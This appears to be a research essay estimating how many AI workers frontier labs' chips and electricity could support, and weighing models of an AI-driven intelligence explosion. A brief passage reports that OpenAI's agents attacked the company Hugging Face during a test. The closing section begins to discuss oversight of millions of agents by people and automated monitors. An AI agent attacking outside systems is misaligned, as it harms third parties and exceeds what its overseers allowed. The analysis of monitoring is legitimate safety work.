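The table applies the October ratio, about 15 workers per H100-equivalent used for inference, to all five developers in the data.

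| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Workers, if half the chips do inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 13 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 12 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 9 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 7 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4 million |

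The figures in the last column are especially rough. The even split is a figure for OpenAI alone, and the other companies' models may need more or less computation per token. The chip counts for Google DeepMind and Meta are less certain than the others, because their parent companies own far more chips and share them among several businesses. OpenAI's count probably leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own cloud customers. Epoch AI's best guess, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), is that those chips would add about 25%.

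Supply grew quickly again in 2026. The same newsletter, from May, relays forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 GW by the end of the year. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The rent is part of a bill of up to $15 billion a year.

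Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to roughly quadruple again, to about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. It would average about 3.8 million over the year. AI 2027 projected an average of 4 million for the leading company, so its forecast of the chip supply looks about right so far.

At the October ratio, half of 7 million H100-equivalents would support about 50 million workers. However, that ratio is more than a year old and is based on GPT-5, at a time when people mostly used chatbots. The growth in chips is much better established than the number of workers each chip supports.

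### Checking the count with electricity

The energy figures from earlier sections give a separate check on daily token output. If half of OpenAI's 1.9 GW went to inference at 3 joules per token, OpenAI would produce 317 million tokens per second, or 27 trillion a day. That lies between the daily figures of 19 trillion for autumn 2025 and 34 trillion for December.

A fairer comparison uses the power needed by the chips OpenAI had in autumn. OpenAI's data centres had about 1,550 watts of capacity per H100-equivalent at the end of 2024 and 1,090 a year later. At those rates, 480,000 H100-equivalents would need 0.52 to 0.75 GW and could produce 15 to 21 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI's figure of 19 trillion is within this range.

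This check is only approximate. Three joules per token is a round number that suits chat answers in mid-2025, and 1.9 GW is the most the data centres can draw, not what they actually drew. At half that power, 0.95 GW, they would produce 14 trillion tokens a day at 6 joules per token and 117 trillion at 0.7 joules. The check makes a hundredfold error in the token count unlikely, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 10 trillion tokens a day from 40 trillion.

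The same totals give the number of running instances:

| Basis | Tokens per second | Instances at 50 tokens per second | Instances at 100 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's count, autumn 2025 | 220 million | 4.4 million | 2.2 million |
| 0.95 GW at 3 joules | 317 million | 6.3 million | 3.2 million |
| Chips in December 2025 | 394 million | 7.9 million | 3.9 million |

These figures are calculated as if every token were output. Epoch AI's count also includes new input tokens, so fewer instances would be writing at any moment.

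### The world's supply

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide. Data-centre operators need time to install them, so Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six. The five developers' 6.1 million is 38% of the 16 million, or 51% of the 12 million. Much of the rest goes to other uses, such as choosing which posts and adverts people see on social media, and to smaller AI companies that serve open models.

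If half of the world's working chips ran language models as productively as OpenAI's did, they would supply about 90 to 120 million human-equivalent workers. An independent estimate by Bojie Li, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), arrives at only 6.8 million. Li's "digital employee" is an agent that writes 100 tokens per second for 40 hours a week, and Li counts how many the world could support in three ways:

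| Method | World supply | Needed for each agent | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $90 billion a year spent on AI services | $864 a month, at $15 per million output tokens | 8.7 million |
| Chips | 3.6 million H200-equivalents for inference | Eight chips for every 15 agents | 6.8 million |
| Power | 10 GW for language models | 650 watts | 15.4 million |

Li concludes that chips are the binding limit and that there is about twice as much power as the agents need. However, the chip count starts from a world stock of only 6 million H200-equivalents. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so Epoch AI's 12 to 16 million working chips would be two to nearly three times as many. Using Epoch AI's figures raises the chip-based estimate to between 14 and 18 million agents, which would use all the spare power.

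The revenue and chip estimates also agree partly by accident. The revenue method covers 40 hours of work a week per agent, while the chip method counts agents running at the same moment, on chips that can run around the clock. Revenue would buy about 17 trillion tokens a day, while the chips could generate 58 trillion. If agents worked in three eight-hour shifts a day, Li's original chips would support 20 million agents, and a stock of 16 million chips would support 54 million.

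Most of the remaining difference from 120 million comes from output per chip. Li assumes that chips average 188 tokens per second each after allowing for spare capacity, while Epoch AI's figures imply about 460, counting new input tokens. DeepSeek's published day of chatbot traffic averaged more than 1,000 output tokens per second per chip. But the programming-agent benchmark discussed earlier implied only about 260 on a much more powerful chip, so Li's assumption seems reasonable for agents with long histories.

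Li adds that an agent can do 10 to 100 times as much as a person when the work consists of code or documents, which would make 6.8 million agents equal to 68 to 680 million people. SemiAnalysis's records give this some support, since they imply that 23,000 to 100,000 output tokens match a day of analyst work. An agent writing 100 tokens per second would produce 2.9 million in eight hours, though few would write that much because real agents spend much of their time waiting for tools. Li expects agents to be no faster than people at work that requires clicking through ordinary desktop software, because they take 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

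### What limits the supply

To make an AI chip, the manufacturer has to join a processor to stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging. The Taiwanese company TSMC does nearly all of this work for AI chips. Li ranks packaging as the tightest of four limits. If half of the world's capacity in each went to digital employees, packaging would allow 75 million of them, memory 150 million, processors 450 million and electricity 2.6 billion.

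Li's packaging figure of 40 million chips only makes sense as several years of production added together. Li gets it from 340,000 wafers a year, which would require about 118 chips per wafer. A standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres and an H100 processor covers 814, so even perfect use of the area would yield fewer than 90 processors and leave no room for memory.

The ranking also understates power as a constraint, because it compares chips with half of the world's electricity, which people already use for other things. Li's figures imply about 1.2 kilowatts per chip, so 40 million chips would draw 49 GW, three-quarters of the 66 GW that Li gives for all of today's data centres. Packaging may well be the limit on the number of new chips, but companies still need power to run them, and a power plant takes 2 to 10 years to build.

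Money is a third constraint. Yearly investment in AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's economic output. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI gives an example in which two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if total investment more than doubled every year, which would require AI to speed up economic growth dramatically.

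Li nevertheless forecasts 1.4 billion digital employees by 2030 and 72 billion by 2035. For 2030, Li assumes ten times as many chips and 14 times the efficiency, which together would give about 950 million. Something else, perhaps higher utilisation, must account for the rest. The 2035 forecast is more than three times what the assumed growth in chips and efficiency would give, so the long-range numbers deserve little weight.

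### Electricity for a large share of human work

The model of AI's electricity demand mentioned in the previous section starts from the other end, with an amount of work, and calculates the power it would need. It works back from what customers pay:

**kilowatt-hours per workday = tokens × price per token × share spent on serving × electricity's share of that ÷ price per kilowatt-hour**

At the central values, 12 million tokens per workday at $1.40 per million cost about $17. Serving the tokens costs 60% of that, or $10, and electricity is 12% of the $10, or $1.20. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is 20 kilowatt-hours.

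With 250 workdays a year, a billion AI workers would use 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, about 15% of the world's electricity. Matching all human work would take roughly 20,000 terawatt-hours, compared with world electricity consumption of about 32,000.

Other figures in this field imply far less energy per workday:

| Basis | Kilowatt-hours per workday | Terawatt-hours a year for a billion workers |
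|---|---|---|
| 50,000 output tokens at 8 joules each | 0.11 | 28 |
| Half of OpenAI's 1.9 GW, shared by 13 million workers | 1.8 | 450 |
| Li's agent, 650 watts for eight hours | 5.2 | 1,300 |
| Working back from prices | 20 | 5,000 |

The top row is the estimate from the previous section, which is probably too low for the largest models in ordinary service. The bottom row is probably too high, because it implies 6 joules for every token, including cached input. Any profit above the assumed margin would also be counted as electricity. If electricity were 4% of the cost of serving, as in the earlier example of a rented H100, the result would be under 7 kilowatt-hours.

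About 2 kilowatt-hours seems a better central guess for the work agents do today, though harder work could easily take ten times as much. At 1.8 kilowatt-hours, matching all human work would use about 1,800 terawatt-hours a year, or 6% of the world's electricity. That would still require about 200 GW of continuous power, three times the capacity of all today's data centres.

The model's author also asks what it would take for AI to do half of all human work by 2030. If electricity generation grew by 1,000 terawatt-hours a year for four years, 4,000 terawatt-hours would be available. The author concludes that this might be enough if a workday took around 10 million tokens. But by the model's own ratios, half of human work needs about 10,000 terawatt-hours at 12 million tokens per workday, so the limit would be closer to 5 million. More efficient chips and models would raise that limit.

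### How many agents OpenAI's researchers run

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) measures how much the company's research staff use agents. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. That is 24.8 hours, or about one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Before June, total agent time was less than total human time.

The figure counts running time, including that of agents started by other agents. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this doesn't mean an agent did three days of a researcher's work in a day. An agent that spends the night on an approach that fails adds as many hours as one that spends it finding a bug. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain its computers.

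Inference use varies widely among researchers. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Three months later, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported use of up to $23,000 a day.

SemiAnalysis's examples suggest that a workday of analyst work done by AI costs $7 to $30. At that price, the $600 a day spent on the typical researcher's AI use would buy 20 to 86 days of analyst work. OpenAI's research has surely not sped up that much. AI research probably takes many more tokens per useful result than building dashboards does, and researchers who don't pay the bill have little reason to limit their use.

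If OpenAI's research organisation had 2,000 people, a number invented for this rough calculation, they would have about 2,100 agents running at any moment on a working day. That is less than 0.1% of the 3.2 million instances that half of OpenAI's power could support at the end of 2025.

The share is larger when measured by spending. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, which is common for quantities with a few very high values, a median of $600 and a top tenth above $7,000 imply an average of about $3,800 a day. For 2,000 people, that is $7.5 million a day, or 5% to 6% of OpenAI's planned compute spending of $137 million a day. Customer prices include profit, so the true share is lower than this. But an agent reads hundreds of tokens for each one it writes and uses more computing power than a chat at the same speed, so the share of instances understates the agents' use. By either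 measure, the researchers' agents used a small part of the total.

That part has been growing very fast. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes recent growth in the value of researchers' usage. If usage started at 5% or 6% of the compute budget and doubled every month, it would take up the whole budget in a little over four months, so this growth can't last long unless tokens become much cheaper. If the $23,000 figure describes the same top tenth as the $7,000 figure, growth had already slowed, because the value rose just over threefold in up to three months, while doubling monthly for three months would have raised it eightfold.

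### Why researchers use so little of the capacity

OpenAI already uses these chips to serve around a billion users, and the tokens in Epoch AI's count are mostly answers to their questions. To run millions of AI research workers on the same chips, OpenAI would have to take capacity away from customers whose payments fund its next set of chips.

OpenAI's records show that chips can move readily from one use to another. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure systems. The number of chips allocated to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but experiments on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips.

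More agents would also need more work that they can do well. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without human help, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. People still choose what to work on, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. One person can set up and check only a limited number of projects. Even the top 1% of OpenAI's workers had about 71 hours of agent time a day in June 2026, equivalent to about three agents running continuously.

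Agents also have to share chips with the experiments they propose, so extra agents proposing experiments would be of little use to a team without the compute to run them. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, and it expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

Comparable figures from other companies are scarce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers track how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their agents and how they divide their compute. The nearest figure for Google is its total token volume, which doesn't separate the tokens used by its researchers' agents from those used for everything else.

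Outside the AI companies, people run fewer agents. Anthropic found that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week with it, or four hours per working day. This figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 24.8 agent-hours, because one person can run several agents during the same hour. But Johnston and colleagues found that only slightly more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, run three or more agents at once at some point in a week.

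## What a large AI workforce would do to the pace of AI progress

OpenAI's researchers use only a small part of the company's computing power for their agents. If models could do AI research from start to finish, the company could use much of the rest to run AI researchers. Some researchers expect this to speed up AI progress enormously within months. Others think the AI researchers would soon run short of computing power to test their ideas, or that organisations would be slow to use the results.

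### The feedback loop

In October 2025, OpenAI had enough chips for about 7 million human-equivalent workers, while the frontier AI companies together employed around 10,000 people. Those 7 million workers could do only the tasks that models could already do, so they couldn't replace the researchers. The argument for a fast takeoff starts from the day that changes. From then on:

1. AI workers find a way to run models with less computation per token, or to make them more capable.
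2. The same chips and electricity support more workers, or better ones.
3. The larger workforce finds the next improvement.

The loop can repeat without new chips or power plants. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that it could produce extremely fast progress on existing hardware.

The loop also has to overcome diminishing returns, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The parameter r measures how strong the returns are. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles:

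**software efficiency ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r**

If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before. But the previous doubling also doubled the number of AI workers, so the next one takes the same time. If r is 2, the next doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work, and twice as many workers finish it in 71% of the time. If r is 0.5, it takes four times as much work and twice as long. In general, when AI does all the research:

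**time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)**

The table applies this formula to a first doubling that takes six months. Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient.

| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 256 years | About 510 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
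| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

Progress accelerates whenever r is above 1, but only gradually when r is 1.2. The formula also puts no upper limit on software efficiency, although real software can't keep getting more efficient forever.

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. They guess that software progress would speed up about eightfold when AI first took over the research. After allowing for limits to software, they give a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

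Davidson's earlier model, from 2023, is broader because, as Davidson and Houlden describe, it includes hardware research, growing spending on chips and the period when AI can do only part of the work. It measures takeoff from AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, and Davidson gave about even odds that this would take less than three years.

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), instead extend recent trends. If chips for inference grow 2.5-fold and inference becomes ten times as efficient each year, the AI workforce grows 25-fold a year. Their tenfold figure is close to the average price decline that Roodman and Bye found, but prices have probably fallen faster than energy use. With the 4.7-fold decline for older levels of performance, the workforce would still grow about 12-fold a year, far faster than any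 company can hire.

### How well anyone knows r

The published estimates of r are not fully independent, because the papers by Eth and Davidson and by Davidson and Houlden both draw heavily on a 2024 study by Besiroglu and colleagues.

The underlying data are also uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten. Much of the measured gain may come from a few innovations that work better the more computing power a developer uses for training. If so, some of the progress credited to researchers required larger training runs, which a software-only explosion would not have. If half of the past doublings depended on scale, an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, and the loop would slow down instead of speeding up.

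Training time is another obstacle. In the table, the tenth doubling takes eight days when r is 2, but training a large model from scratch takes months. Better serving software can go into use without retraining, while a new model design usually can't. Eth and Davidson reply in their post on the paper that algorithmic improvements have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient too, so each run could take less time than the one before. That seems right, but a developer would have to use its gains to shorten training runs instead of improving its models.

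### Many workers on the same problems

A research group with twice as many people rarely makes twice as much progress. Some of them try the same idea, and others wait for a result they need. Economists often describe this with a parameter λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

**effective research effort = (number of workers)^λ**

With λ at 0.5, a million copies count as a thousand. Copies of one model might duplicate work even more than people do, because they start with the same knowledge and may have the same ideas. But they could also share everything they learn almost at once.

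Going from 10,000 people to 7 million equally able AI workers multiplies the staff by 700. The effect of that jump on research effort depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Increase in effective effort |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7-fold |
| 0.5 | 26-fold |
| 0.8 | 190-fold |
| 1 | 700-fold |

This penalty, λ, is easy to count twice. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a second parameter, φ (phi), for how past progress affects the difficulty of further progress. If compute isn't a constraint, the paper's loop accelerates when r = λ / (1 − φ) is above 1. An estimate of r based on the actual growth of research staff therefore already includes λ, so it would be wrong to use that estimate and also shrink the workforce with λ at every later step. The penalty does need separate treatment at the start, when the workforce jumps suddenly.

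Faster workers largely avoid the penalty. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" as a speedup as useful as giving employees four working hours for every normal one. If λ is 0.5, a company would need 100 times as many people to match a tenfold acceleration. Fewer, faster copies could therefore contribute more to research than the human-equivalent count suggests.

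Extra AI workers also can't help with tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better AI technology: each unit of computing power does more research, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. Because the tasks are complements (each is more useful when the others are done too), cheap AI workers eventually have to wait for people.

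As in the earlier example of a ten-task job, if humans still do 10% of the work, the speed-up cannot exceed ten times. Cutting their share to 1% raises the limit to 100 times. Lower energy per token brings a company closer to the limit, but only more capable models can raise it.

### Experiments need the same chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models and measuring the results, which requires chips. If a million AI workers had to share only as many chips as a thousand would use, they might have far more ideas than they could test.

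How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily more thinking can replace more experiments. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula from economics, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. With equal weights on labour L and research compute K, it is:

**research output = (½ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½ × L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))**

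When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(K × L). The table starts with K and L both at 1 and increases only labour (L). It leaves out the penalty for parallel work.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | What the loop needs to accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | r above 1 |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | r above 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | Just under 2 times | Past progress must make new ideas easier to find |

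At a σ of 0.5, an unlimited workforce could at most double output. Whitfill and Wu consider the condition in the bottom row fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion. The middle row shows that the usual threshold of 1 for r applies only if compute isn't a bottleneck. With a σ of 1 and equal weights, Davidson and Houlden's middle value of 1.2 for r would be too low for an explosion.

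Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a company buys far more compute per employee when compute becomes cheap relative to wages, then each can probably replace the other. Their first model estimated σ at 2.58, which makes an intelligence explosion plausible. Their second estimated it at −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra workers are useless without more experiments.

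The two models define an experiment differently. In the first, a unit of computing power is equally useful whatever the size of the company's best AI model. The price of computing power fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it. In the second, an experiment has to be close to the size of the best AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. Companies kept paying for these experiments, which suggests that hiring more researchers couldn't replace them.

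The data can't show which model is right. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run is therefore constant, so the estimate near zero deserves particular caution.

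Still, some experiments probably have to be large. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the example of multi-query attention, a method from 2019 that saves memory. Its developers tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't scarce, so the benefits weren't obvious. It later became very useful in large models. A million AI workers limited to small experiments might have dropped the idea.

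The need for large experiments also weakens Eth and Davidson's reply that better algorithms let experiments use less compute. Whitfill and Wu point out that such algorithms help research and training equally. If an experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the best training run, a company with the same number of chips can run only as many experiments as before. AI researchers could avoid this limit if they learned more from small experiments than people can.

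### One budget for workers and experiments

Workers and experiments compete for the same chips, so a company has to choose how to divide them. With a research budget of 100 units of compute, a σ of 1 and equal weights, an even split gives an output of 50. Using 90 units for workers and 10 for experiments gives 30, and a 99-to-1 split gives about 10. A workforce that used nearly all the compute would therefore make much slower progress than one about half the size.

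This also limits how far a drop in energy per token can speed up research. If better serving software halves the computation per token, the company can run twice as many workers on the same chips, but its experiments need as much computation as before, so research output rises by only 41%. If the improvement also halves the computation needed for training, the company can run twice as many experiments too, and output doubles. Efficiency gains that help only inference therefore add less to the feedback loop than to the number of tokens a company can sell.

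*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists four inputs that could run short: human labour, inference compute, experimental compute and training compute. A company could relieve a shortage of one kind of compute by moving chips from another use, but if its total number of chips were fixed, it would eventually be short of all three kinds.

In *TasteVal*, a benchmark from P-Zero Research, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) directly tested whether thinking can replace experiments. They gave Claude Opus 5.0 research problems and required it to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model then needed less experimental compute to reach a given result, by a factor of 1.38, but the total cost rose by 53%. The 95% interval for that factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra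 thinking may not have reduced the experimental compute needed.

At the benchmark's prices, the extra thinking cost more than it was worth. A 1.38-fold gain on a 40-hour run is worth about 15 extra hours on an H100, or $38 at $2.50 an hour. The extra thinking cost around $140, by a rough calculation from the published costs. But if the same amount of thinking before a 1,000-chip experiment produced a similar gain, it would save about $38,000. AI labour should therefore be most useful as a substitute for compute when planning the most expensive experiments.

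### How well models do research

Jaffe and Sherburn built *TasteVal* mainly to measure experimental taste, which is skill in choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them. A model proposes each experiment, and a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs it on one H100. The eight tasks include choosing training data and training small language models. The researchers paid 24 human experts to do the same tasks with that agent, and compared each model with the best human attempt on each task.

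The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much compute as the human experts to reach the same results. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Opus 5.5 cost $282 per attempt, including the chip, while the experts cost $9,123.

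When AI is used to speed up AI research, a multiplier of 2.3 would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. Sceptics of a fast takeoff emphasise compute more than any other limit, so this is some of the strongest evidence against them. But several other results in the same study support the sceptics.

The quality of the final results, regardless of how much compute a model used, doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no acceleration. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from chance. The benchmark also supplies the research problem, so it doesn't test the ability to choose one, which is much of a researcher's skill.

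None of the 540 final model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn examined contained a component new to the research literature, nor did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts' submissions didn't contain any either. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time and compute for anyone to invent something, so the result is weak evidence about whether models could.

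Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into two existing models of AI progress. In the AI Futures Model, this raised the chance of a "taste-only singularity" from 51% to 88% and moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. In a taste-only singularity, better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts, and the calculation assumes that skills the benchmark doesn't measure improve as fast as those it does.

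The other model, by Cunningham and colleagues, uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They calculated that progress would sustain itself if each extra point increased research effort by about 15%. From reported productivity gains, they estimated that each point adds only about 9%. When the model also includes AI getting better at choosing which experiments to run, progress sustains itself under most of their assumptions, but only if AI directs all the experiments and the company spends nothing on human researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress cannot sustain itself once experiments take up more than about 30% of the budget.

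METR's tests of public models also show a gap between well-defined and open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task that the best models could complete was doubling every four months on METR's original tests. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

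Developers can train models most easily on tasks that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics. Much of AI research can be checked this way, since a lower error rate is easy to recognise, but a choice of research direction may take months to prove right or wrong. A huge AI workforce could therefore speed up the easily checked work long before it improved the choice of directions, and human judgment would become the scarce input.

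### Whether AI research has already sped up

METR studied AI's effect on the pace of AI progress inside Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that on well-defined tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively put AI's share of the acceleration at 80%. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year.

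The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which matters most here.

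If progress has really doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains the reasoning step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is at METR but didn't work on the assessment.

- Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. For overall progress to double through software alone, software progress has to become about 2 to 3 times as fast.
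- Software progress needs labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and σ is 1, labour has to become more productive by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
- Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes a still larger boost, perhaps 10-fold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold boost, close to Cotra's figure, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Cotra also says that, on a naive extrapolation, compounding gains would lead to superintelligence within a year. A single doubling is weak evidence for that conclusion, and based on the public data, the increase could be as low as a factor of 1.1.

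Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raises a more specific objection. If AI made its researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to:

**labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45**

In this model, labour alone would have to increase 3.5-fold to double the pace of software progress. If research compute grew in proportion, each would only have to double, and labour would account for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve this objection, because experiments use chips separately from training.

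If AI labour caused most of the acceleration, research could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips. But the acceleration would fade when growth in research compute slowed if it had also required a large increase in that compute. Tadepalli infers this increase from Anthropic's incentives, so the objection is plausible but unproven.

OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher in August 2026 is also ambiguous. Agents may have removed a bottleneck in writing and running tests. But Epoch AI expected OpenAI's computing power to roughly quadruple that year, and a company with so many more chips would probably run more experiments even without agents. OpenAI expects compute to matter more as other limits ease, as the CES formula predicts when labour becomes abundant and σ is 1 or lower.

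People still set OpenAI's research priorities. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company aims to have an automated AI researcher, which could set its own questions, by March 2028. The loop in which AI improves AI won't run without people until a company has such a researcher.

### Organisations as a slower limit

Even a very fast research programme might change the world slowly. In a November 2026 essay with Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argued that people and institutions change more slowly than AI and will set the pace of its effects. A hospital, for example, has to test a new system, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, however quickly the developer releases a better version.

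This argument is stronger for the wider economy than for AI research. An AI company can adopt its own tools without asking a regulator or persuading customers, and its product is software. The feedback loop could run for some time inside a few companies while most other workplaces changed little. But those companies would still depend on outside money, and slow adoption by customers would leave them less to spend on chips.

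AI companies also face institutional limits. According to Kahn, OpenAI paused some training after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. If a company has to check its AI workers' output before using it, the speed of those checks limits how fast it can move.

### Evidence that would favour each side

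The most useful test would be a period in which a company's research compute stayed flat. Under the fast-takeoff view, progress would keep accelerating as AI workers improved. If compute is the main limit, the pace would level off within months. So far, research compute and AI's abilities have grown together, so their effects are hard to separate.

How companies divide their chips between AI workers and experiments would also help analysts estimate σ. As AI workers become cheaper, a company would spend a growing share of its research budget on them if it can readily substitute them for experiments, but a shrinking share if σ is below 1. Anthropic has proposed publishing how developers allocate compute, and several years of such data would give a much better estimate of σ than headcounts and assumed ratios. Analysts would have to allow for models learning to do new tasks, because that increases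 spending on AI workers whatever σ is.

Other evidence could come from the research itself:

| Question | Result that favours a fast takeoff | Result that favours a slower one |
|---|---|---|
| Do findings from small experiments hold for the largest models? | Usually, and AI predicts when they will | Often not, so companies must keep running large tests |
| Do more agents on a project bring results sooner? | Yes, even with thousands of agents | Gains level off after a few dozen |
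| Can models choose good research problems? | Experts prefer the models' choices | People still set nearly all priorities |
| Does the rate of progress keep rising? | It doubles again with little extra compute | It stays at about twice the old rate |

The last row needs careful measurement because a company could double its benchmark scores by concentrating on work that computers can check, with little change in harder research. METR's finding that none of the AI-designed tests were useful is therefore a good baseline. If METR's staff began to use such tests regularly, that would be stronger evidence of automated research than another doubling in the length of coding tasks AI can complete.

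## Whether people and automated monitors could oversee so many AI workers

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were running about one agent each around the clock, which is few enough for a person to keep track of. OpenAI's chips could support millions of agents. Nobody could read everything that many agents write, so oversight would depend on how much people can safely leave unread and how well other AI models can check what people don't read.

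### How many readers a million agents would need

The average person reads 238 words per minute, or about 5 tokens per second. An agent generating 100 tokens per second writes enough to keep about 19 people reading. A million such agents would need 19 million readers at any moment, or 57 million people working in three eight-hour shifts.

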